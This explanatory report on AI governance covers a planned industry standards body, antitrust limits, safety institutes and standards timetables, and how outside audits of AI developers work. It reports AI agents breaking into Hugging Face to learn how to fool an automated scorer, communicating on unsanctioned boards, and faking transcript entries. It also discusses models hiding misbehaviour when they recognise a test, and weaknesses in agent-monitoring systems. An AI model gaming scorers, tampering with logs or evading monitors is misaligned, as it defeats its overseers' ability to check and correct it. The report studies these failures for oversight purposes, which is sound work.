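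The planned Standards Authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should keep their voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. A working group has considered Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, for leading positions. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises the US government's AI testing centre. 李 cautions that nobody had yet formally approached some of the people on the list.

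The plan leaves out the features that make FINRA more than a voluntary association. The founders have not announced a duty to join, an agency that must approve the rules, or an outside appeal, and Stan notes that they have not set out any enforcement powers. If FINRA's largest members wanted a rule that small brokerages could not afford, the small firms could object during the SEC's comment period, and the SEC could reject the rule. A small AI developer facing such a rule could complain only to the companies that wrote it.

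The Standards Authority does not seem to have launched yet. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported a hoped-for launch at the end of 2026 or in early 2027. A news aggregator claimed in October that the body had already started work, but offered no confirmation. Until the founders publish a charter or a list of members, it is best regarded as a plan. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have a forum for discussion, the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in 2023 to work on safety standards and evaluations, among other things. A person involved in the Forum's work told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations mainly to answer public concern.

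### Who gets shut out

Critics fear that large companies will write rules that only they can meet. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them and who may take part.

Something similar happened in 1980 with a far simpler product, plastic tubing for wires inside buildings. The members of a US fire-safety association were to vote on whether its model electrical code should allow the tubing. Makers of steel tubing recruited 230 people to join, attend the meeting and vote against it, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic tubing sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to treat the campaign as protected political lobbying. The steel companies had broken none of the association's rules. Anyone founding a new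 standards body should therefore take great care over who can join and who can vote, and the Standards Authority's founders have not settled either question.

Compliance costs can exclude competitors even when the vote is fair. If testing and documentation cost $20 million a year, a company with $40 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of its revenue on them, while a company with $100 million spends 20%. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* makes this argument about the voluntary accord that six large companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, since all six already had most of the staff and committees it calls for. A rule that applies only above a capability threshold spares most small developers, but not one with a very capable model.

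Developers who publish their weights cannot filter other people's requests, ban users or withdraw a dangerous version. A protocol that required every developer to be able to shut its model down within 24 hours would therefore ban publishing weights without mentioning them. That may be the right outcome for some models, but companies that sell access to closed models should not make that decision.

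The Standards Authority does not expect to assess Meta or many open-source developers at first, according to 李, though they could come under its standards once their models are capable enough. This would spare them the costs in the short term. Once covered, however, they would have to follow benchmarks that their competitors had chosen without them, and dangerous open models would escape assessment in the meantime. The founders could avoid both problems by giving open-weight developers seats on the drafting committee from the start.

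### When rivals agree on rules

Competitors who write rules together may also break competition law. The Sherman Act, the main US statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing and similar deals outright, and judge most other cooperation by the "rule of reason", asking whether it does competition more harm than good. A safety motive does not by itself make an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned its members from competing on price. The society had argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, and the court refused to consider whether that was true.

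The antitrust risk of a shared protocol depends on what the companies agree on. US agencies stated in 2014 that competitors could generally share technical information about cyber threats, such as malware signatures. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers this a useful precedent for sharing model vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques. Discussions about release dates, investment in training, technical standards or the pace of development are riskier because they affect what each company sells and when.

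The biology clause from the previous section contains both kinds of agreement. Using a common test with ten attempts per question doesn't reveal when a company plans to launch. The rule that 14 days must pass before wider use affects timing, so a competition lawyer would ask whether testers need two weeks. The companies would face less legal risk if they could show that the tests take that long, and if each continued to set its own launch dates without telling the others.

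AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A bill from Senators Banks and Schiff would exempt only the sharing of information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

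Officials from both parties nevertheless think companies can work together on safety under existing law. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards.

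The agencies can give such guidance without a new law. A company can describe its plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to object. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that the department and the FTC are also revising their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. But a letter from one agency does not stop a state or a private company from suing. By November 2026, a plaintiff had already filed a lawsuit alleging that leading AI developers had coordinated to slow progress, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says that existing joint-research statutes give only partial protection.

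The comparison with FINRA also applies to antitrust. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions were immune from antitrust law because the SEC had the power to supervise them. An AI body without federal oversight could not rely on that argument. Oversight would therefore serve both its founders, who want antitrust protection, and their competitors, who want a check on the body. Common tests and incident reports can probably go ahead under current law, but the companies would be unwise to attempt a joint slowdown until a public authority supervises it or Congress requires it.

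### Government institutes

A government institute has no model to sell, and its researchers can test models from several competing companies. The UK founded the first one in November 2023. It grew out of a taskforce that had spent four months recruiting people who could evaluate frontier models (Carter, *UK Launches “World’s First” AI Safety Institute*). The UK renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The US institute, also founded in 2023, is part of the Commerce Department and is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Japan, Canada, South Korea and Singapore soon set up their own institutes.

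This experience would help with drafting. Someone who has tried to make five different models reveal what they know about pathogens can judge whether ten attempts per question are enough. Institutes in other countries may also notice what American companies overlook. For example, Singapore's institute checks whether safeguards work in languages other than English. The biology clause does not include this test, but any drafter could add it in a sentence.

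However, most of the institutes can only advise. *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*, a Digital Watch survey of the early institutes, found that all except the EU's AI Office needed more regulatory authority. The British and American institutes have depended on developers to let them test models before release. Although nobody at such an institute profits from the models, it may hesitate to write a rule that the developers dislike.

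Politicians can also change an institute's direction quickly. In January 2025, on his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the executive order behind much of the US institute's early work. That June, his commerce secretary removed "safety" from the institute's name and refocused it on national security and American competitiveness. A protocol that depends on one such institute could change with the next election.

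Some members of the Standards Authority's working group doubt that CAISI has the resources to keep up with the growing demands of testing, 李 reports, and they have not settled how the two bodies would divide the work. OpenAI has also called for a stronger CAISI. It would make sense for the government to decide what the tests must show and check a sample of the results, while outside laboratories run most of the tests. If Congress then made the rules binding, the antitrust problem would also largely disappear, because companies would be following a law rather than an agreement among themselves.

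The institutes could also write rules together. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three ways to do this. The institutes of the countries that signed a declaration on AI safety in Seoul in 2024 could lead, the US and its partners could work with China, or the process could be open to the whole world. A small group of allies would probably finish first, but it would leave out the Chinese developers, whose safety frameworks received some of the lowest grades in the Future of Life Institute's index.

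### Formal standards and their timetable

Standards bodies have the most experience of getting competitors to agree on technical rules. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, have had a joint committee on AI since 2017. Each participating country has one vote, which protects small countries from large ones. A final draft passes if two thirds of the participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it, so a little over a quarter of the votes can block a text.

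An ISO standard takes about three years from proposal to publication. If someone had proposed one when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it would have come out around the end of 2025. By then, companies were selling agents that could work on a computer for hours, and the committee would have had to cover them in a standard it had planned for chatbots.

The joint committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, appeared in December 2023. It sets out how an organisation should manage AI, including who is responsible, how to assess risks and what records to keep. Companies can be certified against it. But it covers every kind of organisation that uses AI, and it sets no threshold for help with biological weapons. Frontier developers have written their own frameworks, which differ in many ways from formal risk management. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) systematically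 compares the two to find where they agree and differ, which a committee would need to know before merging them.

Delays in writing standards have caused problems for the EU. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Once the Commission accepts a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. The bodies missed their April 2025 deadline. That October they adopted emergency measures, including skipping the last formal vote on some drafts, and aimed to finish by the end of 2026. A month later, the Commission proposed postponing the legal duties. The standards also don't cover the severe risks of frontier models, for which the EU relies on its code of practice.

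Membership fees are small compared with the cost of experts' time. Experts may spend hundreds of hours in meetings, usually at their employers' expense, which large companies can afford more easily than charities or universities. In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory reported that more than half the members of the European AI committee came from companies or consultancies. Formal voting rules limit what this majority can do, but the people who write the drafts still have an early advantage.

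Slowness matters less for subjects that change slowly. A committee could spend three years defining an incident, the format of test logs or the qualifications of an auditor, and most of its work would still be useful at the end. A pass mark for a biology test should not take that long. Other groups, including Appia, an initiative that OpenAI supports, are trying to make existing standards usable sooner. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, Appia will turn international standards into practical criteria that outside assessors can apply.

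### An international body

Harm from a frontier model can spread beyond the country where it was built. According to AI Central, OpenAI's agents spent months probing government databases, including that of Australia's national healthcare system. Australia could not have prevented this with rules for its own developers. In October 2026, about 400 scientists signed an open letter calling for containment standards and a registry of AI incidents.

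Containment rules and registries would both work better if they were international. If only one country requires strict containment, a developer can train its model elsewhere. A national registry may also miss a pattern that would be obvious in reports from ten countries. Most developers could accept these rules without agreeing on which abilities are catastrophic, so the rules may be easier to negotiate than thresholds. But compliance would be hard to check, because inspectors would need access to some of the most secret computer systems in the world.

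In September, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI. Singapore, one of the 21, also proposed a United Nations framework convention on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*. In a framework convention, states first agree on general aims and leave the binding details to later treaties, which can take more than a decade. Governments adopted the climate convention in 1992, and the first binding emissions targets, in the Kyoto Protocol, took effect in 2005.

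The Paris call for AI safety and security, from November 2026, took much less time because it is only a declaration. The Canadian news site BetaKit reports that Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it together with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. All signatories agreed to help develop and follow common technical standards.

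The governments of the United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. This is a serious gap because most of the leading developers are in those two countries, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the promises. Still, two of the three founders of the planned Standards Authority have now accepted common standards in a document that governments helped to write. So has Cohere, whose chief executive had called the American companies a cartel. This suggests he was sincere about wanting to be included. Google and the two governments can still join.

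The American position will be hard to change. Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, said in October that the new problems of cybersecurity could not be handed to slow-moving international institutions. He has a point about speed, given the history of the climate convention, but it does not follow that each country can manage alone. Britain plans to try again when it leads the G20, a group of large economies that includes the US and China. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants G20 leaders to approve a global agreement on AI in Manchester in November 2027, according to the Associated Press's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*.

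### Dividing up the work

Different bodies can write different parts of the protocol. The containment rule for coding agents, for instance, needs a definition of an outside connection, a test, a required number of test runs and a duty to warn others. Developers can start warning one another now, since sharing technical details of an escape is the kind of cooperation US antitrust officials have encouraged. Government institutes can design the test and repeat it on models from different companies. ISO can work more slowly on the definition and the log format.

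Independent chairs working under a public authority, as in the EU, are best placed to set the number of runs and the limit for passing. They can change a figure within months, without the consent of the companies that must meet it. They should disclose their meetings with developers, include people who work on open-weight models, and stay in office to revise the first version. The US has no such panel yet. Congress could create one and give CAISI the power to approve its rules, much as the SEC approves FINRA's. The three companies' Standards Authority could then do the testing under supervision.

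## How does an outside audit of an AI developer work?

Someone outside the company has to check whether it follows the rules, whoever writes them. Brundage and colleagues borrow the steps for doing this from industries with a longer history of auditing. The auditor and the developer first agree on what the audit covers. The auditor then gets access, gathers evidence, runs tests and drafts findings. After hearing the developer's reply, the auditor publishes the findings, and returns when something important has changed.

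The outside investigation of OpenAI in the summer of 2026 went through most of these steps. It took place after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their six days on OpenAI's premises in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. An investigation of one incident is narrower than an audit of a company, but the practical problems are much the same.

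### Scope and criteria

On 28 July, METR published a list of questions that outsiders should ask after an AI agent has misbehaved. A day later, the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions on METR's list and covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test the agents were taking had contributed.

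The agreement left out three of METR's harder topics: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI also limited the period to 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the agents' earlier use of unsanctioned message boards, which began in May, and their continued compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The report therefore does not show whether OpenAI's safeguards work, as the investigators make clear.

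Brundage and colleagues describe judging a whole company by the part that someone happened to examine as an "abstraction error". An auditor may test the flagship product and miss an internal model with far wider permissions. Two safe components may be dangerous once engineers connect them, and a company with a well-protected public service may store its model weights carelessly. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. These audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

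The auditor also needs criteria, meaning an agreed account of what would count as good enough. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) gives an example for one danger, a model that works against its developer's attempts to control it. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, thinks a developer should be able to support four claims:

- Training did not reward such subversion.
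- Strong tests found no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
- The developer would notice subversive reasoning if it occurred.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature, because companies rarely make structured claims that an outsider could prove false and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Her objection applies more strongly to some of Apollo's claims than to others. An auditor can check the training tasks for any that rewarded a model for disabling its monitoring. But no one can yet say which tests would be strong enough to rule out a tendency, so an auditor who approves a claim that a model lacks some tendency is largely giving an expert opinion.

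Auditors can write down their questions, measures and pass marks before they see any results. This makes it harder to later choose a standard that favors the auditor or the developer.

### Getting access

METR also proposed what access investigators of such behaviour should have. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The table compares the proposed access with the access the three investigators had at OpenAI.

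| METR's proposal | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents, but not of the internal research model behind the other 95% |
| Read complete transcripts or recreate the incidents | About 1,300 transcripts, including the models' unedited reasoning, most of them with small gaps |
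| Interview staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Search the training data automatically for similar behaviour | Nothing, since training was out of scope |
| For a more thorough investigation, remove parts of the training data and see what changes | Nothing, for the same reason |

The investigators could therefore describe in detail what happened but couldn't test an explanation of why. OpenAI told them that its own researchers didn't have access to the research model either. The investigators also had no direct access to OpenAI's data systems and had to ask staff for each dataset.

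For audits that cover training, Apollo Research suggests expanding access in stages. Evaluators could start by testing intermediate versions of a model, which requires no access to the training data. Next, they would inspect the data, the training tasks and the model's attempts at them. Eventually the developer would also share the decisions it made during training, such as which datasets it added after seeing something worrying. This last stage matters because a developer can train away the visible signs of a problem without solving it, and the finished model may not show that this happened.

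Developers have good reason to guard this material, since a leak could help a competitor or a hostile state. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its public systems for weaknesses, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Auditors can reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises or on monitored computers. They can also split the work so that only a few people see the most sensitive documents.

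The auditor's tests must also be kept secret from the developer, which could otherwise train its next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. Auditors can also plant distinctive strings of text in their tests and later check whether a model has learned them. Engineers have worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute to try out secure computing environments that protect both sides' secrets at once, but by January 2026 they had done so only on small systems that were not in use.

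If a developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about the withheld material, as financial auditors do in some cases. Otherwise a developer could improve its audit result by hiding the most damaging records.

### Evidence that nobody could read in full

Auditors also have to check whether the material they receive is complete. For the first two visits, OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a sample can show how the attackers behaved, but it does not reliably show how many other agents saw the message board and stayed out of the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, from a simple search for agents that had used the board.

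The investigators then picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but because of gaps in the transcripts, the dataset contained a bit over 90% of that activity. OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication through the software, and the investigators did not examine that estimate closely.

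The board's records contained about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes). The investigators used AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, and these agents often managed large teams of other agents. OpenAI provided the computing credits, worth roughly $400,000. The agents wrote well over 1,000 pages of analysis, and the investigators checked as much of it by hand as they could.

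Wijk and colleagues reported that the AI agents made errors that the humans did not notice for some time, and probably others that they never found. GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries may be too charitable. It was also one of the models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed.

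The investigators thought a sensible human with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes, but no human team could have read so much in six days. Readers can trust the rough number of messages more than the descriptions of what the agents were trying to achieve, because the investigators could check the number against the raw data.

The records were not fully reliable either. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained faked entries that showed an agent running one command when it had run another. The investigators found only small, obvious trials of the technique, but they could not rule out subtler ones. In October, METR recommended treating the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security. An auditor who relies on logs should therefore check whether the agent could have changed them.

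### Repeating the developer's tests, or running new ones

Outside experts can check a developer's results or produce their own. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) calls the first "confirmation" and the second "robustness", and describes three ways to confirm results. Assessors can repeat the developer's tests, check whether the tests measure the right thing, or judge whether the results support the developer's conclusion about safety.

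Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 37% on the biology test in the rewritten clause above, just under the 40% limit. An assessor repeats the test with the same questions and settings and gets 38%, so the report was honest. A second assessor reviews the method and finds that a third of the questions cover ordinary microbiology and reveal little about weapons. Another reads the developer's argument and objects that a score so close to the limit doesn't show the model is safe to release. All three assessors work within the developer's own approach.

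An independent tester builds her own test. She writes new questions with a virologist, gives the model better tools, and tries to get past its refusals as an attacker would. The model scores 52% on this test, which is about as difficult as the developer's. The developer's 37% may still be an accurate result for its own test, but that test was too weak, and the developer could not have discovered this by repeating it.

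The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold, with independent tests added for those near or above it. This saves effort, but developers usually estimate that distance from their own tests. A developer that tests badly will think its model is far from the threshold and see no need for the independent test that would correct the mistake. A shared protocol could avoid this by requiring at least a small independent test of every frontier model.

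METR has done both kinds of work for Anthropic. It has reviewed several of the company's risk reports, which is confirmation. In early 2026, one of its staff also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and discovered several new weaknesses. That autumn, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and found a number of weaknesses. Reviewing documents alone could easily have missed the weaknesses at either company.

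The Forum also lists a use of outsiders it calls supplementation. For example, a company without virologists may hire some to design its tests. Their expertise improves the tests, but because they are doing part of the developer's job, someone else should audit the result.

### Findings, the developer's reply and publication

An outside investigation can correct a developer's first account. In July, OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by the intended method, and they were looking for a general way to fool the scorer. They also believed the scorer would read their transcripts, which explains why they were so interested in faking them. The right fix depends on which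 account is correct. If the agents were after the answers, guarding the answers better would help, but agents that want to deceive a scorer may try to deceive the next one too.

Before publishing, auditors show a draft to the developer, which can correct factual errors, supply evidence the auditors missed and object to their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to record these replies, include them in the final report where appropriate, and send unresolved disputes to arbitration. The investigators at OpenAI changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to the company's comments. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. Comments on emphasis and tone go further than factual corrections. They may have improved the report, but readers would need to see them to judge that.

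The final report should state what the auditors examined and what they left out, what they concluded and why, how sure they are, and what the company should change. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full version to the board and senior executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public would get a summary, with the auditor's confirmation that it is fair.

### Four levels of assurance

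An audit finding of "no problem" means little unless readers know how hard the auditors looked and whether they trusted the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs in the table are their own very uncertain estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could detect | What they would miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, with filters on and off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides | $300,000–$600,000 |
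| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; a partial view inside the models; samples of training logs; safety cases; interviews across the company | Negligence; departures from policy; cherry-picked test results; basic security failures | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, training data and safety decisions; constant monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Extremely sophisticated deception, for example through tampered monitoring or chips | Several million dollars a year |
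| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They suggest this group could include, for example, any company that, in the past year, had a system within three months of the best. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be practical by the middle of the year. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if significant investment began soon.

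The biggest jump is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but they still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. AAL-3 drops most of that assumption, so auditors need a way to discover activities the company has not disclosed. One method is compute accounting, which compares the computing power a company has with the work it reports. A company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its records account for only 60 million, the auditor can ask about the other 12 million, which may be idle time, poor bookkeeping or a secret training run.

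Even AAL-3 would not satisfy someone convinced that the company would cheat at every opportunity. Brundage and colleagues think an agreement between the United States and China may require AAL-4, because each side would assume that the other would cheat whenever it could.

The investigation at OpenAI doesn't exactly match any level. The investigators saw the models' unedited reasoning and talked with staff, which went deeper than a minimal AAL-1 audit, but six days is shorter than even an AAL-1 audit is meant to take. They also had to trust OpenAI on some important points, including its assurance that it had not redacted the transcripts, though they noticed no sign that it had. The value of the computing credits alone fell within the estimated cost of an entire AAL-1 audit. If AI agents do much of the reading in future audits, these cost estimates may well be too low.

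A shared protocol should state which level of audit it requires. Otherwise one company could commission a three-week test of a single product, another could open its records for a year, and both could truthfully claim to have passed an independent audit.

### Between audits

Some parts of a company change faster than others, so Brundage and colleagues suggest auditing them at different intervals. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as who makes safety decisions, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would prompt an extra review, and software would continuously monitor the product for changes. Each certificate would name the model version, safeguards and form of release it covers, and would lapse or drop to a lower grade if any of these changed materially. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material.

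METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is an early attempt at a periodic review. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information and access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without their developer's permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the review in late 2026. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) calls such reviews of companies much more promising than assessing a single model on its release, at least for the danger that models pursue goals of their own.

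Internal auditors can help in the meantime. These employees check the company's work and have some independence from the teams that build its products. Brundage and colleagues do not consider them independent enough to reassure the public on their own. But they work at the company all year and know systems that an outside auditor might need weeks to understand. The Frontier Model Forum likewise sees outside assessment as a supplement to internal safety work.

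Internal auditors may be most useful for ensuring that good records exist before outsiders ask for them. At OpenAI, the transcripts did not show when each action had happened, and the company said it couldn't reconstruct this with the time and computing power available, so the investigators had to estimate the times. An internal auditor who regularly picked a few agent runs and tried to trace every step could have discovered this gap months earlier. She could also check whether managers had carried out the last outside audit's recommendations. Ideally, she should report to the board, since the managers whose work she checks might not want to hear her findings.

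### Why a clean result may mislead

A model may behave well in an audit because it recognises the test. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of both deception and "evaluation awareness" could appear harmless during an audit and act differently in use. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 4% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, the auditors will measure a rate of only 0.4%. Running more tests of the same kind will make that estimate more precise but won't correct the error.

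Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes includes a remark that the situation looks like a test. Auditors can count these remarks and compare the model's behaviour with and without them. They can also make the tests more realistic, for example by copying the files and tools of an actual workplace.

However, a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. To detect this, Apollo wants white-box access, which lets evaluators see and change what happens inside the model. With this access they can use steering, which means strengthening or weakening patterns in the model's internal activity while it runs. If behaviour gets worse when they weaken the patterns linked to recognising a test, the earlier good results were partly a response to being tested. Testers used steering in alignment evaluations of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model.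 Steering depends on finding the right patterns, so finding no change in behaviour is reassuring but not conclusive. An auditor at AAL-1 cannot use steering, because that level only allows sending the model questions and reading its answers.

Auditors can avoid the problem in part by studying records of a model's ordinary work, as Apollo did for its claim about internal use. These records can be manipulated too, as the faked commands at OpenAI showed. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. But the agents apparently did not try to disguise their reasoning, and they often stated their plans openly in it. The investigators learned a great deal from this reasoning, but auditors will lose it as a source if future models stop writing their plans there.

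A model may also score well because it was trained for the test. Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether companies have taught their models to do well on published alignment benchmarks. For instance, a model can learn the expected answers to a set of moral dilemmas without behaving any better when it does real tasks. The obvious remedy is to use tests the developer has never seen, which is another reason for auditors to keep their tests secret.

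Even a fairly chosen sample may be too small. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments that led to the break-in, and about 1,200 of them used the message board. An auditor who read 30 transcripts at random could easily have missed all 1,200. She would have done better to focus on agents with impossible tasks, since they had the most reason to cheat. Auditors can choose transcripts this way, as long as they don't present the result as an average for the whole system.

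Finally, the company may change the system after the auditors leave. The digital fingerprint in the rewritten biology clause would show whether someone had swapped the model, but not whether someone had loosened a filter. At AAL-2, auditors therefore check that the company is actually using the systems they examined.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of the final version could have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo proposes placing outside evaluators inside the company, with the same access as employees. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends that such assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The assessments would first examine how the company monitors its internal agents,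 what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned.

Two companies have begun to try this. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

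Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months and assess the four claims about subversion. In the first stage, they will see "selected" models and intermediate versions, along with relevant training data and monitoring systems. If OpenAI makes the selection, Apollo could examine every model it receives and still miss the one that matters. Apollo does plan to state in its reports which questions it could not assess.

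## Can auditors be independent of the companies they examine?

OpenAI can shape Apollo's audit by picking the models that Apollo sees. A company can also choose its auditor, pay for the audit and edit the report before the public reads it. An auditor's independence therefore depends on who does each of these four things.

An auditor can be independent in some ways and not in others. An accountant who audits a listed company may look at any of its books, but the company hired and pays her. An investigative journalist owes the company nothing and can print what she finds, but she sees only what someone leaks to her. The arrangements that AI companies set up in the autumn of 2026 fall between the two.

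### What OpenAI promised and what it signed

In his September essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would follow Anthropic. He also spoke of "employee-like access". OpenAI reached agreements with its four assessors two months later and linked them to the accord it had signed at the White House, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. thezvi noted that OpenAI did not mention Altman's promise.

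Transluce evaluates AI models for safety risks, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The table lists the terms that OpenAI and the assessors announced.

| Assessor and task | What it may see | Whom it may speak to | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research: whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and intermediate versions, relevant code and training data, records from training runs, monitoring systems | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo may suggest names | Two reports, after OpenAI has removed confidential information |
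| METR: misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) | Samples from that run: intermediate versions, the model's attempts at tasks, monitoring records | Depends on the access agreed with OpenAI | Its findings, after OpenAI has removed confidential information |
| Transluce: the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Its findings, except results about models that OpenAI uses only in-house |
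| Goodfire: monitoring and debugging of training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | OpenAI's researchers, who are the main audience for its work | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds |

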